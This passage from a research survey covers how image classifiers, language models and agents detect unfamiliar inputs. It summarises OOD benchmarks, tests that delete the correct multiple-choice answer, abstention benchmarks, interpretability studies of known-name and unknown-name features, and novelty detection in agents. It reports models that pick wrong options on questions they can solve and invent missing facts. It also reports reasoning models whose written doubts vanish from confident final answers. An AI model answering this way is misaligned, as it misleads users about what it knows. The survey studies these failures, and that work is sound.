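| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

The best model, EVA02-L/14 from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. On the hard subset, the 2025 group recognised 86% of fictional things but only 39% of culturally specific ones and 28% of fine detail and texture. On the full set, it scored 11.6 points lower than the 2021 group for culturally specific things.

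These yearly averages are weak evidence about progress. All four models from 2025 are base-size versions of SigLIP2, and the 2023 average includes two models that recognised only 0.5% and 10.6% of the hard subset.

A failure in this benchmark doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept, either. The right phrase could be the picture's best match and still fall below the threshold. Some pictures may also not show what their label says. Luo and colleagues kept web-search errors in the initial collection and relied on their filters to deal with them, but they chose the hard subset by picking pictures that match their label poorly, which would tend to concentrate such errors there. Web pictures make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the hard subset.

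### Familiar categories in difficult pictures

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps common categories such as people and vehicles but selects pictures in which they are hard to recognise, for example because the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. The pictures come from collections of everyday and street scenes. An object goes into the hard set if both CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, match it poorly to its correct label, and into the simple set if only one does.

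For each object, Lin and colleagues asked whether the picture contains it and, separately, whether the picture does *not* contain it, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. They tested ten models that answer questions in words, most of them from 2024. GPT-4o was right 92.0% of the time on ordinary pictures, 73.4% on the simple set and 65.1% on the hard set. Gemini scored 91.1% on ordinary pictures and 63.5% on the hard set. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's.

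Lin and colleagues call this semantic novelty because models get little training on these versions of the objects. Luo and colleagues call it covariate shift, which fits better because the correct labels stay the same. A model that overlooks a pedestrian at the edge of a street scene may still have a good concept of pedestrians. OODBench therefore shows that broad training doesn't make recognition reliable, but it doesn't test how models handle unknown classes.

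### Whether models report their failures

Neither benchmark measures whether a model reports its failure to recognise a concept. OODConceptBench applies the threshold to the model's similarity scores, and OODBench uses yes-or-no questions.

Luo and colleagues' additional tests give some indirect evidence. The CLIP model used to select the hard subset recognised 60.5% of the full set but only 15.0% of the subset, a fall partly due to how the subset was built. Yet the average entropy of its predictions over 1,000 ordinary labels barely rose, from 3.72 to 3.76 out of a possible 6.91.

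A standard detection test was just as insensitive. With pets as the known classes, its AUROC for separating unfamiliar pictures from known ones was 0.83 on both the full set and the hard subset. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it was about 0.40 on both, which is worse than guessing. But CLIP's features do contain useful information, because a simple classifier trained on the features of 30 labelled pictures from the benchmark and 30 ordinary ones could tell new examples of the two apart 87% to 89% of the time. A direct test of self-report would let a model answer "I don't know" and measure how often it does so for the concepts it fails to recognise.

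## Tests of language models with no correct option

A language model, a network trained to continue text, can answer "none of these", so researchers can test directly whether it reports that something is missing. They take a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly, delete the correct option and ask again. The model should then choose none of the remaining options.

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the options are 398, 408, 418 and 428. After the testers delete 408, the correct answer, two models choose 418. The first had chosen 408 from the full list, so it can do the multiplication but failed to reject a list with no correct option. The second had also chosen 418 from the full list. Its wrong answer was still available, so its choice is no evidence about whether it would abstain. A third model that cannot multiply might abstain both times and get credit for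 rejecting the shortened list. A fair test therefore measures how often a model picks a wrong option on questions it has shown it can solve.

### Wrong choices on questions the models can solve

For *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung built a test by deleting the marked answer from the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. The remaining options are not always all wrong. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options include the equivalent ratios 1:4 and 15:60. Kim and Jung removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because of such duplicates or doubtful answer keys, which left 1,118.

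Each model reasoned in writing and then chose one of the nine remaining options or answered "ABSTAIN". The prompt listed 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and included an instruction to abstain if no option was correct. No model could earn the 4 points, but omitting them would have revealed that the correct answer was missing. A question counted as reliably solved if the model had answered the full version correctly all three times.

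| Model | Accuracy on full questions | Wrong choices after deletion, all questions | Wrong choices after deletion, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
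| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to these failures. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.0-Flash solve almost the same share of the full questions, but Claude picks a wrong option about twice as often as Gemini when the correct one is removed. Qwen3-8B's first place is doubtful because only 77% of its responses were usable. Most of the others were unfinished. GPT-5 and the Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting and Claude at a medium one, so some of them might do better at a higher setting.

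Under this scoring rule, choosing an option raises the expected score whenever the option has more than a 20% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with different penalties. Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which move the break-even chance to 11% and 33%. On reliably solved questions, no model's rate of wrong choices varied by more than 1.5 percentage points. This is limited evidence that penalties don't affect the models' choices, because a model that gives an option a 90% chance should choose it under all three rules. The penalty would have to reach 36 points for that choice to only break even.

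The wording of the instruction mattered much more. The table shows wrong choices on reliably solved questions under three instructions, with the penalty fixed at 1 point.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
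| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling a model to abstain when unsure probably helps little, because a model that has worked out 408 is not unsure about the product. It has to consider that the list might not include the correct answer, and only the last instruction mentions that possibility.

The failures were more common outside mathematics. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it reliably solved, and Qwen3-8B did so for 32.7%. These questions had three options left instead of nine, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

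### Tests of newer models

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, in September 2026. They took groups of five questions about the same passage and deleted the correct answers to two of them. In one format, the model saw all the remaining options in a single pool and could write "none" for any question. In two others, it saw each question separately, and "none of these" was either listed as an option or allowed only by the instructions.

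| Model | Wrong choices, pooled options | Wrong choices, "none" permitted | Wrong choices, "none" printed | Answerable questions declined, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |

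The same model can thus look reliable or unreliable depending on how the test lets it abstain. Listing an explicit option to abstain reduces wrong choices for every model, but it also makes most of them decline more questions whose correct answer is present. An operator would have to weigh the reduction in wrong choices against the additional unnecessary abstentions, much as with false alarms from a novelty detector.

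These rates include questions that the models could not solve, but that does not explain every wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right answer from the full pool 81% of the time, yet it gave a wrong answer to 38% of the questions whose answer was missing. The models also answered with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Neither this study nor Kim and Jung's covers the strongest models available in December 2026, so how often those models fail on questions they can solve remains unmeasured.

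### Earlier models and human test-takers

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) gave models simple additions with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the correct sum anyway. GPT-4o solved every addition when one option was right but never objected when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 0.1% of the time without a warning and 99% of the time when warned that the correct answer might be missing.

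That test partly measures whether a model will break a formatting rule. When Góral and colleagues dropped the instruction to reply with a letter, models rejected lists with no correct answer more often. Some models obeyed even when the options were absurd. When the options for an addition problem were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one, while Llama 3.1-405B always refused.

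People make similar mistakes. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, the volunteers answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and caught 2.02 of the other three, but 14 caught none. The paper's statement that over 80% of participants struggled does not fit these figures. An average of 2.02 means the volunteers caught 101 in total, so at least 29 of the 36 who caught any must have caught all three.

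In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the results of 28 models with earlier findings about students. In one study they cite, students' average exam scores fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy also fell by about a third, from 90.1% to 60.3%, and most models lost between 30% and 50%. Both comparisons include questions that the test-taker could not otherwise answer, so some of the loss may come from lucky guesses that were no longer possible.

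The models' loss was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem first computes an answer and then looks for it among the options, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another. That would also explain why GPT-5-mini did so much worse on Kim and Jung's mixed questions.

Yet models that compute the right answer do not always choose the right option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models 300 school word problems for which "Something else" was always correct. GPT-4o chose it 97.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 16.7%, although GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly in 80% of cases. In a version where the correct answer could be any option, some models kept recalculating until they reached a listed number. Such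 recalculation accounted for about 29% of the faulty answers from Gemma, a small open model, and 14% of those from Llama.

GPT-5-mini still did something similar in Kim and Jung's test. It calculated a sum as about 1.582, found no such option and chose 1.618 as the closest. The option marked correct in the full question, 1.581, isn't exact either, so the model had to choose the nearest value there too. In another case it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was missing. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and decided that 6 "must be" the intended answer.

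### Unsolvable questions about pictures

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, extended the test to models that answer questions about images. They distinguish three kinds of unsolvable question. With a photograph of a cat, a tester could ask which animal it shows but offer only "dog" and "rabbit", ask the same question but offer only "Tuesday" and "Friday", or ask what colour the bus is. GPT-4V and other leading models of the time all struggled with these questions to some extent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* treats the task as an extension of OOD detection to question answering.

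As with image classifiers, plausible wrong answers are harder to reject than obviously wrong ones. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that two models abstained almost perfectly on pictures of dogs when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. Performance collapsed when the wrong options were plausible and the right one was missing. Adding "none of the above" also reduced accuracy when the right answer was present, with one model's accuracy at naming birds falling from 61.4% to 55.7%.

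### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

A question can also lack an answer because it leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These cover missing information, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion, unclear requests and questions whose answer nobody knows. A second language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

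Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. Larger models abstained barely more often than smaller ones, and training for reasoning made models abstain less. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When key facts were deleted from a word problem, the reasoning models often made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

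Letting s1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers do not reflect this.

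These findings seem to conflict with tests in which written reasoning helps. In Kim and Jung's study, GPT-4.1-mini chose a wrong option on 27.6% of reliably solved questions when it reasoned first and 58.4% when it answered at once. The results may differ because the tests leave out different things. A model can work out an answer that is missing from the options, but not a missing fact such as a dog's weight, and a long chain of steps gives it more chances to assume one.

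### Why models choose a wrong option

One explanation is that models have learned the conventions of tests, in which some option is nearly always right. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 2% of its calculations, half of its mistaken results are not among the options, and one list in 1,000 lacks the correct answer. When the model's result is missing from the list, there is about a 9% chance that the list lacks the correct answer, so it is sensible to recalculate or choose the nearest number. If one list in ten lacked the correct answer, the chance would be about 92%, and the model should keep its own result.

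This explanation fits the large effect of telling models that there may be no correct option, and the similar errors that people make. But Kim and Jung's models were told this and still chose wrong options on 9% to 46% of the questions they could solve. Convention explains even less well why a model would answer an addition problem with "chair".

Training may also reward models for answering even when they don't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, abstaining can never score higher than guessing. They found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave statistics exams to 15 models. Some questions depended on results from an earlier question that the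 models had not seen. A model that recognised this and drew no conclusion still got zero for accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). For a model with probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points.

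Their argument shows what an optimal test-taker would do, but not that this incentive caused the failures. Comparisons between stages of training give more direct evidence, which is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the Tülu family of models abstained less after the training stage that rewards automatically checked answers. Góral and colleagues found that Qwen2-Math-7B rejected 99% of lists with no correct option before its developers trained it to be helpful and 16% afterwards. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences.

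Training can therefore increase or decrease abstention. When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with "none of the above" options, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was right. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong, so the model had partly learned to choose "none" more often.

Another possibility is that models rank the options without checking whether the best one is correct. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes this because models still chose answers from lists that contained only wrong ones. Softmax has the same weakness, since it compares the known classes only with one another. Eltahir and colleagues' pooled questions support this explanation for weaker models. When all five correct answers were present but the model had to find each among 20 options, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy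 fell from 70% to 47%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 96% to 92%. The smaller model had apparently been getting many answers right by eliminating the few alternatives written for each question.

GPT-5-mini sometimes noted that its answer was not among the options and chose another anyway. Failure to check cannot explain these cases. The model seems instead to have assumed that the question must be answerable, which it may have learned from tests in its training text or from rewards for answering.

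### Knowing what is missing

A model that has calculated 17 × 24 can check whether 408 is among the options. If it isn't, either the list or the calculation is wrong, and the model can repeat the calculation to find out which. In such a test, only the list of available answers is too narrow, which is the mildest of the three limits that a system can exceed.

The food inspector had no such help before she thought of contaminated test strips. Her only clue was an improbable result, which sometimes occurs even when the true hypothesis is on the list. Even if she had suspected that a hypothesis was missing, she would not have known what it was or how to check for it.

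A perfect score on an answer-removed test would not show that a model can notice possibilities it has never conceived of. A poor score is also inconclusive, because the model may have assumed that one of the options was correct, as is normal in exams. An agent making its own plans has no comparable reason to believe that its list of outcomes is complete.

The models in AbstentionBench did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, with almost perfect results on one dataset. But a model may have read that nobody knows the answer, in which case it is recalling a known gap in human knowledge rather than noticing an unfamiliar possibility. To test for unawareness in the strict sense, researchers would have to keep a concept out of the training data altogether, which is hardly practical for a model trained on a large part of the public internet.

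## Evidence from inside networks

A model that answers "none of these" may have detected something new, or may only have failed to match the input to a known class. The two processes give the same answer but would miss different inputs, so researchers measure what happens inside the network to tell them apart.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that image classifiers detect unknown classes mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones. It concerns detectors that flag an image as novel when its maximum logit is low. Suppose a classifier's logit for "cat" adds 2 for fur, 2 for whiskers and 1 for pointed ears. A cat scores 5 and a bicycle 0, so a detector would flag the bicycle even if the network had no feature that responds to wheels or pedals.

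Two researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and counted the features with an activation above 1 for each picture. The average was about ten for pictures of known classes and about six for pictures of the other four classes.

They then looked at which features go missing, using a classifier with eight known classes, such as dogs and trains, and seven unknown ones, such as cats and buses. They blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp, so any feature whose activation changed had to depend on the object. In the novel picture with the highest novelty score, these features added about 7.5 points less to the top logit than they do in an average picture of the class that logit represents. Of this shortfall, 6.2 points came from features that respond to parts of the object and count in favour of the class, and 1.1 came from features that become active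 when an expected pattern is missing. Only 0.1 came from features that respond to parts of the object and count against the class, as a wheel might count against "dog".

Across all 857 novel pictures, the features that count in a class's favour accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the pictures that looked least novel, these features were more active than in an average known picture.

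The hypothesis predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look novel. Blurring the known objects had this effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector will miss a novel object beside a familiar one. For example, a picture of a cat next to a bicycle still has fur, whiskers and pointed ears, so it still scores 5.

Dietterich and Guyer didn't test this second prediction, but other work supports it. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection of test sets, the network that detected oranges behind a flying fox made this mistake. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) reports that its detector had trouble with small unknown objects beside larger known ones. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, also warn that known objects can mask novel ones. They propose finding each object in a picture,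 scoring it separately and looking for large differences between the scores. This only helps if the first step finds the novel object.

Training on more classes also helps a network detect unknown ones. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 extra classes alongside ten known ones, its AUROC for ten unknown classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Pictures of unknown classes still activated fewer features than pictures of known ones. The researchers compare such networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment, which grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines and were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

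*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found that, for a classifier of handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets, which share strokes with digits, were harder to detect than noise, as the hypothesis predicts. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors limited to familiar features will consistently miss anomalies that consist of new features, and calls for methods that capture those as well.

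Dietterich and Guyer originally predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the logit uses only the features that matter for each class. It did in all five of their tests, but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found the opposite in a network whose pre-training on a larger dataset may have given it features that cover much more than the known classes. The hypothesis is therefore best supported for logit scores in networks trained only on the known classes.

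### Features for known and unknown names

A language model represents text as a long vector at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this vector by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or sparse feature, often corresponds to one recognisable thing, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate it. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the vector while the model runs.

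In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The features that best separated the two groups across all four categories were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

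Steering with the unknown-name feature made the smaller model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Steering with the known-name feature instead made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name mentioned earlier.

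As expected, the unknown-name features were also active more often, and the known-name features less often, on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. Even if none did, the songs were new examples of a concept the models already had.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

A feature that is active for unknown names seems to contradict the familiarity hypothesis, because its presence indicates that a name is unknown. A 2025 Anthropic study suggests how the two fit together. Researchers traced which sparse features in Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to each word of an answer, then checked the traces by turning features up or down.

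When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no record of him. Researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant had switched these on, so the model declined by default. Other features for unfamiliar names added to the effect, and they too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared. When the question was about Michael Jordan, his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The signal for an unknown name thus appears to be a default that stays on unless the model recognises the name.

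The same mechanism can lead to an invented answer. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. They explain the error as follows:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as any question does.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's does.
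3. These features suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, although the model doesn't know which papers Karpathy wrote.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model makes a plausible guess. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and the paper is one of the best known in that field.

When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model again declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

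These traces cover only part of the computation. The researchers had to change features by much more than those features normally vary, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Does the model use these features?

Strong steering can change a model's answer through parts of the network that normally play no role in producing it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. They first reproduced the original result, raising the share of questions that Gemma 2 declined from 33% to 79% by steering with the unknown-name feature.

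They then set the feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions. This changed the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature far beyond its natural range on the same word raised the share by 12 points. A separate direction for refusing instructions changed behaviour by 29 points within its natural range, so the test could detect an effect.

In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known names with questions about unknown names and swapped a feature's value between them. "Installing" puts the unknown name's value into the question about the known name, and "removing" does the reverse. Each percentage in the table is a share of the natural difference between the two questions. The last row, on subject-verb agreement, is an example of a strong result.

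| What Che and Li swapped | Model | Reproduced by installing | Eliminated by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| 147 features for singular and plural | Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% |

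None of the effects in the first two rows is clearly different from zero, so although the single features work well for controlling the model, there is little evidence that it relies on them. The broader directions do better, and in Llama the installed value is nearly enough to produce the behaviour. Removing that value from Llama has little effect, perhaps because later parts of the network compensate.

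Familiarity still affects these models' answers in some way. Gemma 2 answered 11 points more accurately when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal state at the name from the common-name question to the rare-name one recovered almost all of this gain. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none, so that feature alone doesn't capture what the model knows about the name.

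The Anthropic interventions were also unusually large, so the same doubt applies to them. However, Che and Li did not directly test the Anthropic circuit, which involves groups of features in a different model.

### Probes for unfamiliar names

A probe, like Li and colleagues' oracle, is a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal activations. It can show that information is present in those activations, but not that the network uses it.

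*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) probed twelve models from four families just before they answered questions about 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so part of the signal may come from how the invented names are spelled.

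Of the four model families, only Gemma-4 ever declined to answer. The largest models of the other three each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, although probes could detect unfamiliarity in their activations. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way cut refusals about unknown or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. As Brzezinka acknowledges, these results don't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

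A model can also recognise a name without being able to answer questions about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. Even the smallest separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it gave consistently correct answers about none of 42 famous athletes. The largest did so for 19. With a more lenient grader, these figures rose to 6 and 33. The Karpathy error, in which a model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer, may therefore be common in small models.

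Probes can predict errors to some extent. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to news reports saying a cause was still unknown. Brzezinka's familiarity probe reached 0.76 for the largest Bielik model and 0.72 for PLLuM, another Polish-adapted model. It reached 0.91 for Qwen3, but that model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real names, so the figure is imprecise. Sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings differed was more consistent, at 0.76 to 0.81 across all four model families, though it requires the model to answer first.

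Results of this kind depend heavily on the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (2026) aimed to separate real error detection from artefacts of benchmark design. Five published methods that use internal activations scored close to chance on every dataset, while two others, SAPLMA and DRIFT, consistently scored above chance.

### What a lack of familiarity can signal

Both bodies of work are consistent with a signal that rises when a network recognizes little in its input. Such a signal should detect far novelty, such as noise given to a digit classifier, and names that were rare or absent in the model's training data. It will also produce false alarms when familiar things are partly hidden. Flagging a rare alias is less clearly a false alarm, because the model gives worse answers when the input contains one.

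The signal should fail when something new is made of familiar parts. A wolf has most of the features of a dog, so a network trained on dogs but not wolves could mistake it for a dog. If a famous footballer changes clubs after a model's training ends, the player's name is still familiar, so nothing suppresses the outdated answer. A new object in a crowded scene can go unnoticed because the objects around it supply the expected features.

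Unlike in image classifiers, training in language models can connect the familiarity signal to a refusal, as in Claude and Gemma. This makes the signal more useful but doesn't widen what it responds to. The language-model studies all used names, and the model can detect an unfamiliar name because it appears in the question. The colonial governor had no such cue, because snakes, hunters and bounties were all familiar to him. Likewise, five positive salmonella tests are unfamiliar only in how improbable they are together. A familiarity signal responds to what is in the input, so it probably wouldn't respond in either case.

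## Trials of agents in altered environments

The bounty's failure to have the effect the colonial governor had predicted was his warning sign. An agent can see its predictions fail in the same way when a rule changes, an action stops working, or another agent adopts a new goal. One odd result may be bad luck, so the agent has to compare its predictions with what happens over many steps. It has an advantage over an image classifier because it can act to find out more.

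### The SAIL-ON programme

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme to build agents that cope with such changes. It ended in 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams designed agents and six designed the tests. The testers kept their changes secret so that the agents' designers could not prepare for them.

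Agents in the programme had to detect a change, characterise it and accommodate it. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these tasks with a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot detects that it has never seen a person before, characterises the person as a guest because of their luggage, and accommodates the novelty by asking for the guest's name and learning their face. If the unfamiliar object is moving but isn't a person, the robot should call staff instead. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent cannot choose a suitable response until it has characterised the novelty.

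SAIL-ON sorted changes into eight levels. The chess examples are from Holder and colleagues.

| Level | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act for themselves | The opponent has a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
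| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player one |
| Environment | Conditions that apply to everything | Every three turns, all pieces move forward a square |
| Goals | What other agents aim for | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Developments that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Each trial began with a series of unaltered games or tasks. The testers then introduced one change, at a point hidden from the agent, and kept it until the end. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent's first alarm came after the change. The testers measured accommodation separately, by comparing the agent's performance after the change with that of an ordinary agent with no means of handling novelty.

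### Comparing predictions with results

Suppose an action normally fails 10% of the time, but 50% of the time after an unannounced change. A simple agent could raise an alarm after a set number of failures in a row.

| Failures in a row that trigger an alarm | Average number of actions before a false alarm | Average number of actions needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
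| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

Each additional failure makes false alarms about ten times rarer but roughly doubles the delay.

Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, measured this trade-off in a more complicated world. They recorded an agent building a pogo stick in a version of the video game Minecraft, a job that takes about 60 actions. In some games they altered the play by fencing off trees, adding trees that were more efficient to harvest, or introducing a character who helped or robbed the player. One of their detectors works as follows:

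1. It describes each moment of the game with 26 variables about the player and the world.
2. A network trained only on unaltered games predicts the current values $\hat{x}_t$ from the previous two or five moments.
3. The detector compares the prediction with the observed values $x_t$. The novelty score is the size of the error, $\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert$.
4. The score for the whole game is the largest error so far, and the detector raises an alarm if this passes a threshold.

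If the network predicts that the player will get one log from a tree and the player gets two, the error is 1, provided the rest of the prediction is correct. Feeney and colleagues removed the names of new objects from the data because an unfamiliar name would have revealed the change.

They compared this detector with one that scores the images on the screen, and with a combination of the two. The table shows results at two thresholds, one that catches 95% of altered games and a stricter one at which 95% of alarms are correct. The prediction detector here uses five moments.

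| Detector | False alarms when catching 95% | Delay in moments | Altered games caught at the stricter threshold | False alarms | Delay in moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 69% | 5.3 | 66% | 19% | 14.4 |
| Predictions | 88% | 10.2 | 5% | 1.5% | 32.9 |
| Both | 66% | 6.9 | 75% | 22% | 12.7 |

The prediction detector was of little use alone, but it improved the image detector. When set to catch nearly every change, the combined detector still raised a false alarm in about two thirds of unaltered games. Its results at the stricter threshold also look better than they would in ordinary use, because the published figures imply that about 85% of the test games were altered. If only one game in 100 were altered, about 3% of its alarms at that threshold would be correct.

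False alarms can stop an agent from working. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes planning software for an underwater robot that was developed in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the robot's situation. At sea, readings vary constantly, so software like this keeps finding discrepancies and making new plans, and the robot may freeze or drift off course. The developers fixed the problem by grouping similar readings so that the software ignored small differences.

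### The Monopoly trials

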